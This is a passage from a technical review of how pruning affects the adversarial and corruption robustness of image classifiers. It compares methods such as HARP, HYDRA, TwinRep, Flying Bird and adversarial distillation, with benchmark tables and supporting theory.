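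The parent networks differed in robustness, which makes the ranking less certain. HARP's ResNet-18 parent scored 49.48% under AutoAttack, HYDRA's 46.92% and ADMM's 44.42%. Removing 99% of the weights lowered these scores by 4.0 points with HARP, 8.1 with HYDRA and 7.2 with ADMM. HARP still did best by this measure, but HYDRA fell behind ADMM on ResNet-18. HYDRA did better than ADMM on VGG-16, losing 7.2 points compared with 10.3.

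The ranking also changes with the strength of the attack. Piras and colleagues plotted robust accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets for the three best methods. HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird usually led only near 8/255, and HYDRA led at larger budgets. Reporting results only at 8/255 may therefore favour methods that fit that budget closely.

Piras and colleagues reran published code for their benchmark and could not reproduce some of the results. On CIFAR-10, the subnetworks of random parents that Fu and colleagues had reported scored around 15 points lower in the rerun. Piras and colleagues asked for the original networks, and their own run may be at fault. Until someone explains the difference, those subnetworks are weaker evidence for the selection account than they seemed.

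### A steadier search for the mask

Training the scores under attack can make the mask unstable. In the made-up network, suppose the search can keep only one output weight and starts with neuron 1's. The attack lowers *b*, which raises neuron 2's output, so neuron 2's score grows fastest and neuron 2 soon replaces neuron 1. The attack then raises *b*, and the search switches back to neuron 1. With small steps, the search alternates between these two forever, because neuron 3's score grows too slowly to catch up. Testing all three neurons separately would immediately identify neuron 3 as the one to keep.

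Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, tried to make such searches more stable. They looked for scores that still give a low loss after a small change:

$$\min_{s}\;\max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|}\;\hat{L}\big(\theta\odot M(s+z,\,k)\big)$$

*M* turns the scores into a mask that keeps *k* weights, and *L̂* is the loss under attack. *z* is a change to the scores, limited in each layer *l* to a fraction γ of their overall size. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, γ was 0.001. At each step, S2AP moves the scores in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, undoes the move, and updates the original scores with that gradient. It starts doing this after five ordinary passes through the data. In the paper's measurements, the mask then drifted less from its starting point.

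S2AP can be added to any method that trains scores. The table gives its effect on robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network and share removed | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 90% | 49.47 | 50.34 | 46.76 | 47.27 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 42.24 | 42.98 | 36.10 | 37.24 |
| VGG-16, 90% | 45.53 | 46.26 | 43.07 | 43.57 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 44.74 | 45.67 | 40.75 | 41.48 |

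The gains are real but small, and HARP stays well ahead of HYDRA. For HYDRA on ResNet-18, the standard deviation between runs was 0.8 to 1.4 points, about as large as the gains. HARP's results varied less, so its gains are more convincing. The mask may not account for all of the gains, because S2AP also applies the same idea to the weights during fine-tuning.

Training details seem to matter more than the S2AP refinement. A ResNet-18 with 99% of its weights removed by HARP scored 42.24% here without S2AP and 45.50% in the earlier benchmark, even though the method, architecture and sparsity were the same.

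### When a few neurons dominate a layer

Choosing the right weights to remove limits the loss of robustness from pruning, but sparsity itself could make a network more sensitive. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that it does when a few neurons or directions dominate a layer. They call such a layer compressible because removing the rest changes it little.

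The argument uses the operator norm, which is the most that a layer can magnify a change in its input. When the attacker's limit applies to each input value separately, the norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the weight matrix *W*, where each row holds one neuron's weights. When the limit is on the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, the norm is the largest singular value of *W*. The singular values are the factors by which the layer stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions.

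Suppose a layer has four singular values of 2.5. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, is then 5. If one direction dominates while the norm stays at 5, the singular values could be 4.90, 0.57, 0.57 and 0.57. The layer is then easier to compress, since one direction accounts for most of the norm. But an attack along that direction changes the layer's output by 4.9 times the attack's length instead of 2.5 times.

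Their Theorem 3.1 puts this in general form for a layer with *h* neurons and *h* inputs. For singular values, it is

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon_\sigma}{1-\beta_\sigma}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k_\sigma}\,\|W\|_F$$

where *k* is the number of dominant singular values, ε is the share of the total that lies outside them, and β measures how unequal they are: the smallest of the *k* is (1 − β) times the largest. In the example with *k* = 1, ε falls from 0.75 to 0.26 as one direction takes over, and the limit rises from 2.5 to 7.4.

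The theorem follows from two bounds on the sum of the *k* largest values. This sum is at least *k* times the smallest of them, which is *k*(1 − β)‖*W*‖₂. It is also a share 1 − ε of the total of all *h* values, which is at most √*h* times the Frobenius norm.

For dominant neurons, the limit is

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\epsilon_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h\,k_r}+h\,\epsilon_r}{k_\nu}\,\|W\|_F$$

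where *k*, ε and β with the subscript ν describe the row sums in the same way. The subscript *r* refers to the weights inside each row: all but a share ε_*r* of a row's size lies in its *k_r* largest weights. So the limit rises when a few neurons dominate the layer, but it falls when each neuron relies on only a few inputs. In a layer with 400 neurons, cutting every row from 400 equal weights to 40 lowers the limit by a factor of about 3.2 if the Frobenius norm stays the same.

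An upper limit can rise without the norm itself rising, so Barsbey and colleagues also derived lower limits with similar implications. They combined the layers to get a limit for the whole network, correcting for how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. In networks with two hidden layers, this limit had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured rise in loss under attack.

To test the mechanism, they trained a network with 400 hidden neurons on MNIST, using a penalty that concentrated the singular values while holding the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer fixed. As the penalty increased, robust accuracy dropped sharply. The attacks lined up more closely with the dominant directions, and their effect on the hidden layer grew relative to the image's signal. The same trend appeared in fully connected networks, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 when a penalty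 made a few neurons or filters dominate. These networks were not adversarially trained. The main attack was AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD. When the limit applied to each pixel, the attack could change a pixel by at most 2/255.

Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall, but the trend remained. In these experiments, the attack budget was 8/255, and half of each training batch consisted of attacked images.

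Dominant neurons also made the networks more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which one perturbation fools a network on many images. Scaling up all the weights made ordinary attacks stronger but did not increase this vulnerability. This supports the explanation, because an attack can exploit the same dominant direction on every image.

Most of these experiments compare unpruned networks that differ in how easy they would be to prune, but one removed filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, one trained with the penalty to prepare it for pruning and one without. Before pruning, the penalised network was less accurate and less robust than the ordinary one. As the share of removed filters grew, the ordinary network deteriorated faster, and the penalised one ended up better on both measures.

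Barsbey and colleagues then made two changes that preserved more clean and robust accuracy under pruning. They let each layer lose a different number of filters so that all layers lost the same share of their total size, and they penalised large differences between the dominant filters. The first change resembles the choice of layer shares that helped in the benchmark. They also found that HARP and another filter-pruning method control the operator norms indirectly, which may partly explain HARP's success.

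### Evidence that pruning does no harm

Other studies conclude that pruning preserves or improves robustness, but several of them tested networks that were not very robust to begin with. Sehwag and colleagues describe *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) as one of several works that use pruning itself as the defence, and note that the method did not succeed at very high sparsities.

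According to Piras and colleagues, Jordao and Pedrini found in 2021 that pruning could improve robustness without adversarial training. They tested only structured pruning and used a one-step attack, so their result provides little evidence about robustness against determined attackers.

The theorem in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* puts a limit on how much reward an attacker can take from a reinforcement-learning controller by distorting what it observes. If the activation functions have a slope of at most 1, the limit is proportional to

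$$\epsilon\prod_{l}\min\Big\{\|W_l\|_F,\;\sqrt{\|W_l\|_1\|W_l\|_\infty}\Big\}$$

where ‖*W*‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute weights and ‖*W*‖_∞ the largest row sum. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these norms, so it can't raise the limit.

But actual sensitivity can increase while the limit falls. When magnitude pruning reduces the made-up network to neuron 1, the product of norms drops from 10.3 to 6.5, yet the network's true slope rises from 3.0 to 4.5. The straight-line distance an input must move to flip the answer shrinks from 0.99 to 0.24. The parent network was robust because its neurons cancelled each other, and the product of norms ignores this cancellation, so the title is true of the guarantee but not of the network itself.

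This theorem is compatible with the work of Barsbey and colleagues. The theorem keeps the surviving weights fixed, so pruning always reduces the overall size of the weights. Barsbey and colleagues keep that overall size fixed and study what happens when it is concentrated in fewer places. Fine-tuning connects the two cases because it can make the surviving weights grow again. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* acknowledges that, because of this regrowth, its guarantee need not improve steadily during training.

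The paper's experiments are stronger evidence than one-step tests. They used simulated robots under four kinds of disturbance: random noise, two attacks based on estimates of future reward, and one that changes the controller's choice of action as much as possible. The unpruned controllers had already learned to resist disturbances. The best sparsity was about 30–50% for two of the robots and 50–70% for the third. At that sparsity, performance under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the unpruned controller, though the gains were smaller and less consistent against one of the reward-based attacks. The controllers were small fully connected networks, and these sparsities are far below the 90–99% common in image experiments.

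Pruning sometimes improves adversarially trained image networks too. When HYDRA removed 90% of the weights of a WideResNet-28-4 trained on house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 93.5% to 94.4%, and robust accuracy under the 50-step attack rose from 60.1% to 62.8%. Magnitude pruning lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 59.4%. In the benchmark, a VGG-16 pruned with HYDRA gained about one point under AutoAttack at 90% removal. Fine-tuning or reduced overfitting may explain these gains. All of these results compare a pruned network with its parent, so they do not test the overparameterisation claim.

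### Removing single weights or whole filters

Theory gives some reason to expect structured pruning to be riskier. In the made-up layer used earlier to introduce pruning, the operator norm, which is the largest row sum, was 1.6. Unstructured pruning trims even the strongest neuron, which lowers the norm to 1.5. Structured pruning deletes the two weak neurons, which leaves the norm at 1.6 but halves the number of neurons carrying the signal.

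Removing filters in a single step can greatly reduce robustness. When magnitude pruning removed half the filters from HYDRA's VGG-16, robust accuracy fell from about 51% to 34.7%, even with fine-tuning. Choosing the filters by HYDRA's scores instead gave 38.0%. With 90% of filters removed, the two methods scored 16.7% and 16.4%, so the choice of method made little difference. A layer has far fewer filters than weights, and every choice removes some that the network needs.

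The benchmark's results for structured pruning are less clear than they look, because Piras and colleagues use "parameter" for either a weight or a whole filter. A sparsity of 90% may therefore mean that 90% of the filters have been removed. Removing a filter also removes the weights that read its output in the next layer. If every layer keeps 10% of its filters, only about 1% of the weights remain, so the fair comparison is with unstructured pruning at 99%. The table gives both comparisons for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

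| Method | ResNet-18, weights 90% | Weights 99% | Filters 90% | VGG-16, weights 90% | Weights 99% | Filters 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40 | 45.50 | 41.59 | 42.83 | 42.02 | 35.62 |
| ADMM | 43.68 | 37.21 | 37.30 | 39.92 | 31.30 | 31.79 |
| PwoA | 45.35 | 28.95 | 28.56 | 30.49 | 15.43 | 18.39 |
| TwinRep | 42.93 | 36.10 | 44.30 | 41.84 | 38.49 | 42.14 |

At the same nominal sparsity, ADMM is 6 to 8 points less robust when it removes filters than when it removes single weights. When about the same number of weights remain, the two methods of removal are equally robust. The same is roughly true of PwoA, which fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate its parent. If the benchmark's sparsities do count filters, much of the apparent loss of robustness from structured pruning comes from leaving fewer weights.

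The choice between removing single weights and removing filters matters more for HARP and TwinRep, but in opposite directions. HARP is 4 to 6 points more robust when it removes single weights, perhaps because it can then spread the few remaining weights over many filters. TwinRep is more robust when it removes filters, even by the nominal figures. It trains each weight as the product of two numbers, which pushes weights towards zero throughout adversarial training, so the network can adapt before it loses a filter. ADMM also shrinks filters gradually, and it lost less than two points when it removed half the filters from a ResNet-18. The two kinds of removal seem to differ most when a method removes whole filters at once, before training has adapted the rest of the network to their loss.

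## Controls: training time, architecture, sparse training and distillation

Besides coming from a larger network, a pruned network has usually had more training than one trained from scratch, its weights may be arranged differently, and its last round of training starts from weights that already work. If one of these other differences explains the advantage, an engineer might get the same result without training a large network. Researchers have tested them separately, though often without adversarial attacks.

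### Equal training time

The best-known test of training time is in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018), whose finding about ordinary training Ye, Xu and colleagues set out to re-examine in 2019. Liu, Sun and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had trained the small network too little by giving it as many passes through the data as its parent, since each pass takes less computation in a smaller network. They trained each small network from random weights twice, once for as many passes as its parent and once for as much computation. To match computation on CIFAR-10, a network with half its parent's operations got 320 passes instead of 160. On ImageNet they at most doubled the number of passes, so heavily pruned networks still got less computation than their parents.

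The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

| Data and parent | What pruning removed | Pruned and fine-tuned | From scratch, equal passes | From scratch, equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Filters | 93.41 | 93.62 | 93.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | Filters | 92.69 | 92.89 | 93.60 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | Filters | 72.56 | 72.77 | 73.03 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-110 | 95% of weights | 92.35 | 91.23 | 91.55 |
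| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 95% of weights | 70.22 | 70.88 | 72.08 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60% of weights | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

When pruning removed whole filters or channels, training from scratch with equal computation did at least as well as fine-tuning in almost every comparison. When it removed individual weights, training from scratch mostly matched fine-tuning on the CIFAR datasets until 95% of the weights were gone, but on ImageNet the fine-tuned ResNet-50 was 1.2 points ahead. The networks trained from scratch in the individual-weight tests used the mask from pruning, so they still depended on a parent network.

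Ye, Gong and colleagues, whose greedy method builds a small network from the parent's neurons, disagreed with the conclusion even for clean accuracy. Their pruned MobileNets lost accuracy when retrained from random weights, so they recommend fine-tuning the inherited weights. If they are right, the pruning rules in the earlier tests may have chosen filters too poorly for the inherited weights to help much, although training from scratch gave better results even against a rule that removes the channels that least affect the next layer. MobileNet is far more compact than VGG or ResNet before pruning, which may be why inherited weights matter more there.

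Liu, Sun and colleagues ran no attacks, and their result may not carry over to adversarial training. Some small networks never start to learn under adversarial training. If a network is stuck giving every image the same answer, training it longer is unlikely to help, although gradually raising the perturbation budget sometimes does. Long adversarial training also tends to reduce robustness on new images, so a fair test would have to stop training each network when it performs best on separate validation images.

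Ye, Xu and colleagues gave their small CIFAR-10 networks extra training time, but they did not match the computation used for the parent. A matched test would be feasible because a width-2 parent gave the width-1 ResNet nearly all the benefit of a width-16 parent, and a pass through the width-2 network takes only about four times as much computation as a pass through the small one. Matching 300 passes through the parent would therefore take about 1,200 passes through the small network, plus some extra to account for pruning. A limited search found no published version of this test.

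### The mask and the inherited values

A pruned network takes both a mask and weight values from its parent. Researchers can separate their effects by keeping the mask and drawing new random values.

Wang, Liao and colleagues tested whether pruned networks benefit from inheriting the parent's weight values, using adversarial training on CIFAR-10. When they removed a preset share of filters from each layer, the inherited values helped little or not at all. They also tried three methods in which the pruning algorithm decides more of the structure, two that remove single weights and one that removes channels. The paper concludes that inherited values almost always help with these methods. They improved robust accuracy in 13 of 17 comparisons, but the size of the benefit varied a lot. It averaged 1.8 points for ResNet-18 and zero for VGG-16. At 90% pruning, where a small network might need the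 most help, it ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 points. These figures may overstate what the values themselves contribute, because the networks that inherited them also benefited from the parent's training.

Reusing the parent's starting values from before it was trained may also help. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that in ordinary training this depends on the learning rate. For a VGG-16 with 80% of its weights removed, the original values raised accuracy by 0.7 points at a learning rate of 0.01 but made no difference at the usual rate of 0.1. The usual rate gave higher accuracy with or without them.

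Li, Wang and colleagues tested how robust the parent has to be. They trained one parent against PGD and another against a one-step attack. The second parent had 89% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 0.4% under PGD, so it had almost no real robustness. They pruned both parents, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and trained the resulting small networks against PGD. These were about equally robust, and both did better than networks with the same kind of mask and new random values.

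They then used the parent that takes less computation to train to speed up the training of a WideResNet-34-10. After 40 passes, the pruned network scored 87.72/50.37 under a 20-step PGD attack, against 86.21/50.07 for the full network after ordinary adversarial training. The whole process, including the search for the mask, took about half as long. Comparing it with the full network doesn't show how a narrow, dense network would have done with the same treatment.

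A good mask may not require a fully trained parent. Chen and colleagues took a mask from the first few passes of ordinary training, once the set of smallest weights had mostly stopped changing between passes. With 90% of a ResNet-18's weights removed, adversarial training with this mask reached 49.09% robust accuracy at its best point, compared with 49.31% for a mask from a fully trained robust parent. On CIFAR-100, at 90% and 95% sparsity, masks from ordinary training beat masks from adversarial training by up to 1.3 points.

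### More width with the same number of weights

These parents were fragile or barely trained, but they were all wide. In *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) tested whether width alone helps by widening networks without adding weights. They chose a mask at random before training and never changed it, so there was no parent and no selection of better weights.

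Golubeva and colleagues' smallest example classifies MNIST digits with 3,970 weights. A dense network with that many weights has five hidden neurons and is about 90% accurate. Spreading the same number of weights over 80 or 160 neurons, with 6% or 3% of the possible connections, raises accuracy to 96.3%. A linear version, with no activation function, also improved, to 92.7%. They take this as a sign that the extra capacity of a wider non-linear network doesn't fully explain the improvement. But the linear version gains some capacity too, since five neurons can pass only five numbers to the ten outputs.

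The next table gives the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Every sparse network has 11.7 million weights, as many as the dense network of width 64.

| Width of first layer | Dense network: weights (millions) | Dense accuracy (%) | Sparse accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 | 68.03 | – |
| 90 | 22.8 | 69.11 | 69.56 |
| 128 | 45.7 | 70.22 | 70.02 |
| 181 | 90.7 | 70.91 | 70.66 |
| 256 | 180.6 | 71.89 | 70.53 |

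At width 181, the sparse network gets 2.6 of the 2.9 points that the dense one gains, with about an eighth of the weights. At width 256 it begins to fall behind. Its training accuracy drops at about the same width, which suggests that it has become too sparse to train well.

Golubeva and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on kernels. A kernel measures how similar a network treats two inputs as being, and in certain conditions an infinitely wide network learns as if its kernel were fixed. They conjecture that a finite network does best when its kernel at the start of training is close to the infinite one. For a network with *d* inputs, one layer of *n* neurons and a share *p* of its connections, the expected squared distance between the two kernels is approximately

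$$\frac{1}{4d}\left[\frac14\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt p}-1\Big)^2+\frac{d}{n}\Big(1-\frac{1}{\pi^2}\Big)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the cost of missing connections, and the second is the random variation that comes from having few neurons. With 784 inputs and enough weights for eight fully connected neurons, the bracketed expression is 88 for the dense network. It falls to about 7 with 160 neurons and 5% of the connections, then rises to 21 with 800 neurons and 1%. In their experiment with this number of weights, the most accurate network was about as wide as the one with the smallest distance.

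None of these networks was tested against adversarial attacks. The closest adversarial evidence is the experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a wide network with a random mask was about three points more robust than a small dense one. So, as in ordinary training, part of pruning's apparent advantage comes from comparing a wide, sparse network with a narrow, dense one.

### Networks that are sparse throughout training

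Sparse training keeps the number of weights small from the first step. In Chen and colleagues' Flying Bird method, the network starts with a random mask that changes during adversarial training. Every 2,000 steps, the algorithm removes the smallest weights and adds the same number, set to zero, where the loss gradient is largest. The share of weights it replaces each time starts at one half and gradually shrinks.

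The table compares this with other ways of getting a ResNet-18 with a tenth of its weights. It gives robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent, and training computation as a percentage of the dense network's.

| Method | Best | Final | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense network | 46.81 | 45.48 | 3 |
| Magnitude pruning of a trained parent | 49.31 | 46.11 | 114 |
| Mask from a few passes of ordinary training | 49.09 | 46.56 | 17 |
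| Fixed random mask with planned layer shares | 49.74 | 48.05 | 18 |
| Flying Bird | 50.97 | 48.10 | 18 |

Flying Bird beat magnitude pruning by 1.7 points at the best point in training and 2.0 at the end, and used less than a sixth of the computation. With 80% of the weights removed, it reached 51.62% at its best point, slightly more than the dense network's 51.10%.

The small dense network received only about 1/36 of the computation used to produce the pruned one, so the comparison does not control for computation. But its robust accuracy peaked and began to fall before training ended, so more passes with the same settings would probably not have closed the gap. A slower learning-rate schedule might have narrowed it.

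Sparse training doesn't entirely rule out a benefit from surplus parameters. Flying Bird changes its mask about 35 times in this experiment, replacing a quarter of its weights each time on average. If no weight ever returned, it would have tried almost nine times as many new weights as it holds at any moment, and these would make up most of the full network. *Balance is Essence* (2023) calls this kind of exploration "in-time over-parameterization" when describing a related method. However, the fixed random mask tries no new weights, and it did at least as well as magnitude pruning.

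Özdenizci and Legenstein (2021), in *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling*, also keep the network sparse throughout adversarial training. Their algorithm drops connections whose strength has turned negative and grows new ones at random, keeping the total number of connections fixed. They report better results than methods that prune a dense network with robustness in mind.

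In *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) compared this method with ADMM, HYDRA and their own TwinRep. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after standard adversarial training, with 99% of the weights removed.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | 46.3 | 47.1 | 48.8 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
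| Sparse throughout | 42.1 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 46.9 | 49.9 |
| HYDRA | 37.9 | 41.6 | 44.4 | 45.3 | 51.1 |
| ADMM | 34.1 | 36.1 | 41.5 | 42.2 | 44.6 |

The method without a dense parent beat ADMM on all five networks and HYDRA on four. But when Li, Qiu and colleagues used the TRADES loss and 500,000 extra images, it was within half a point of HYDRA on VGG-16 under AutoAttack. On WideResNet-28-4, HYDRA led by 1.9 points at 90% sparsity and 2.6 at 99%.

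The WideResNet results on photographs of house numbers are not a useful comparison between the sparse method and HYDRA. The sparse method scored much higher, but HYDRA's training had evidently gone wrong, since its network, with 90% of its weights removed, scored 88.8% under a one-step attack and only 30.6% under AutoAttack.

### Extra parameters that exist only during training

TwinRep trains each weight as a product of two numbers, *w*₁*w*₂, which doubles the number of trainable parameters without changing what the network can compute. After 30 of 100 passes, it removes the smallest products. At the end, it multiplies each remaining pair to get an ordinary weight, so the extra parameters don't make the finished network larger.

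If *g* is the loss gradient for the weight and η the learning rate, one small training step changes the product by about

$$-\eta g\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

An ordinary weight would change by −η*g*. A weight of 0.25, stored as 0.5 × 0.5, changes by half as much, and a weight of 0.01, stored as 0.1 × 0.1, changes by only a fiftieth as much. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks both products by the same proportion. Small weights therefore tend to shrink towards zero unless the gradients from the data consistently make them grow, and pruning can then remove them with little damage.

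Li, Qiu and colleagues ran the natural control, which was to train and prune an ordinary ResNet-18 on the same schedule.

| Weights removed | Ordinary weights | TwinRep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5/51.1 | 81.2/50.0 |
| 90% | 78.0/48.2 | 78.8/49.3 |
| 99% | 71.2/40.5 | 76.2/47.1 |

TwinRep's doubled parameters raised robust accuracy after pruning by 6.6 points at 99% sparsity, but did not make the full network more robust. The benefit disappeared when the researchers multiplied the pairs together before training, so it comes from how training proceeds rather than from the starting values. This is some support for the idea that surplus parameters help training, but TwinRep still begins with a full-width parent network, so it can't show that a small network could do without one.

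Replacing a weight matrix with a product of two matrices does not always help. Golubeva and colleagues did this for each weight matrix of a ResNet-18, and clean accuracy fell even though the network could still compute the same functions. Li, Qiu and colleagues used a similar product when removing whole channels, and it raised robust accuracy from 37.1% to 47.7% with 70% of the channels removed.

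TwinRep's lead was also smaller when other researchers tested it. In the benchmark by Piras and colleagues, with 99% of the weights removed, TwinRep's accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.9 points higher than HYDRA's on VGG-16 but 2.7 points lower on ResNet-18.

### A teacher instead of a parent

In distillation, the small network (the student) inherits neither weights nor a pruning mask from the large one (the teacher), so any benefit has to come through the teacher's outputs.

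Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, train the student to give the same answer on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as teacher, a MobileNetV2 student reached 50.22% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 44.46% for the teacher and 38.21% with ordinary distillation. Their students were also clearly more robust than adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, also report that compact students can acquire the robustness of large teachers.

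A better teacher does not reliably give a better student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tested many published robust networks as teachers for a ResNet-18. The student scored 46.46% under AutoAttack when trained with TRADES and no teacher. Averaged over six distillation methods, some teachers raised this score by more than three points and others lowered it by more than three.

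Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the failures to images that the student is too small to learn robustly. They trained each of four architectures 60 times on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds. MobileNetV2 got 8,979 training images wrong in all 60 runs, ResNet-18 got 5,217 wrong, and WideResNet-34-10 got 1,559 wrong. This suggests that small networks have a limit that better training does not easily remove. None of the runs used pruning, though, so pruned networks might learn some of these images.

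Their theory uses two classes and a student that can't detect the feature that identifies a hard image. Let *z* be the student's score in favour of the correct class on the attacked image and *T* the teacher's score on the clean one. The slope of the distillation loss with respect to *z* is

$$\sigma(z)-\sigma(T), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Since the student can extract nothing useful from the image, *z* starts near 0 and σ(*z*) near 0.5. If the teacher is undecided, *T* is also 0, so the slope is zero and the image does not change the student. If the teacher is confident, say *T* = 5, the slope is −0.49, and training keeps pushing the student towards an answer it can reach only by memorising noise. An attacker can then exploit the memorised noise on other images. A fixed label has the same effect as a completely confident teacher.

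To test this on real images, Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods: a 70-layer WideResNet with very high confidence on the hard images, and a 34-layer one with very low confidence on them. Under AutoAttack, students averaged 40.68% accuracy with the high-confidence teacher and 50.59% with the low-confidence one. About half of the gap under PGD came from overfitting late in training, so early stopping would have narrowed it. Across a larger set of published teachers, the more robust ones tended to produce less robust students.

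The student's size still affects its robustness. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026), one method used a teacher of 46 million parameters and gave students of 11, 5 and 1 million parameters robust accuracies of 51.78%, 48.82% and 44.29% under the hardest of four attacks. Versions with two teachers lost robustness faster as the student shrank, perhaps because a very small network can't use that much guidance.

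### From a small network to a large one

Wang, Liao and colleagues also passed weights in the opposite direction, from a small network to a large one. They pruned the large network, trained the resulting small one adversarially for 120 passes, and copied its weights back into their old places. They reset the other weights to their original starting values and trained the whole network for another 45 passes.

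On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 that started from a small network with a fifth of its weights reached 81.15/47.46, compared with 78.57/44.68 with the usual training. ResNet-18 improved only from 82.84/49.40 to 83.14/49.59. The usual training took up to 240 passes or more, so longer training does not explain the gain, although shorter training may have reduced overfitting. A good start from another network can evidently help even when that network is smaller. Some of the benefit of pruning could therefore come from training in stages, whether or not the earlier stage is overparameterised.

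A limited search of work up to 2026 found no study that compared all these approaches at equal network size and computation. The results in the table below come from different networks and attacks, so the remaining advantages are not directly comparable.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What remained of the advantage of pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal computation after filter pruning | Shape and training computation | Almost nothing in clean accuracy; untested under attack |
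| Equal computation after removal of single weights | Mask and approximate training computation | 1.2 points of clean accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet; little on CIFAR except at 95% sparsity |
| New random values in the pruned structure | Structure | 1.8 points of robust accuracy on average for ResNet-18, none for VGG-16 |
| Mask from a fragile or barely trained parent | Share of weights removed and later adversarial training | Little or nothing |
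| Wide network with a fixed random mask | Number of weights | Nothing over magnitude pruning when each layer had a planned share |
| Sparse throughout adversarial training | Number of weights and layer widths | Nothing in most tests; up to 2.6 points for HYDRA on a WideResNet |
| Two factors per weight during training | Layer widths, schedule and final size | Not a test without a parent; the factors added 6.6 points at 99% sparsity |
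| Distillation | Student's architecture | Unknown, for lack of a direct comparison with pruning |

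## Corrupted images, new domains and rare examples

Images from a camera on a cheap device are more likely to contain fog, sensor noise or an unfamiliar object than to have been altered by an attacker. Pruned networks often do worse on such images than their accuracy on clean images suggests, although some pruning methods have the opposite effect. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a pruned network only with the unpruned network it came from.

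### How much of a network is spare

Engineers usually decide how far to prune by checking accuracy on clean test images. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, examined whether the same amount of pruning is safe on other data. They defined a network's prune potential as the largest share of weights that a pruning method can remove before the error on a given kind of data rises by more than a set margin. Their margin was half a percentage point:

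$$P(\mathcal{D}) = \max_{m}\left(1-\frac{\|m\|_0}{p}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{pruned})-\mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{parent})\le 0.5\%$$

Here 𝒟 is the kind of data, *p* is the number of weights in the parent, and *m* is any mask the pruning method produces. Suppose a parent misclassifies 7% of clean images and 30% of noisy ones. Removing half its weights raises these figures to 7.1% and 30.4%, and removing 90% raises them to 7.4% and 32%. If these are the only two pruned networks, the prune potential is 90% on clean images but 50% on noisy ones.

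Liebenwein and colleagues proposed prune potential as a measure of how overparameterised a network is. If a network needs half its weights to classify noisy images, those weights are not surplus, even if it can classify clean images without them.

They pruned networks in rounds and repeated the full training schedule after each round. They then tested the networks on images with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage, at the third of five severity levels. The table gives the prune potential, in per cent, for the method that removes the smallest weights across the whole network.

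| Parent and data | Clean images | Average over types of damage | Worst type of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 0 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 77.9 | 0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 0 |
| WideResNet-16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 | 0 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 81.6 | 76.8 | 0 |

A zero means that even the lightest pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a point. This happened to ResNet-20 with several kinds of random noise. The average fell most in a network that labels every pixel of a photograph, from 58.9% on clean images to 11.6% on damaged ones.

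These falls look worse than the underlying errors because the margin is so small. Averaged over all types of damage, pruning raised ResNet-20's error on corrupted images by only about two or three percentage points more than on clean images.

The WideResNet lost almost no prune potential, and Liebenwein and colleagues suggest that wide layers may absorb noise better. But prune potential can't be used to tell whether a larger parent gives a better small network, because the final size changes with the parent. ResNet-110 has roughly six times as many weights as ResNet-20, so keeping 22% of its weights leaves about four times as many as keeping 33% of ResNet-20's.

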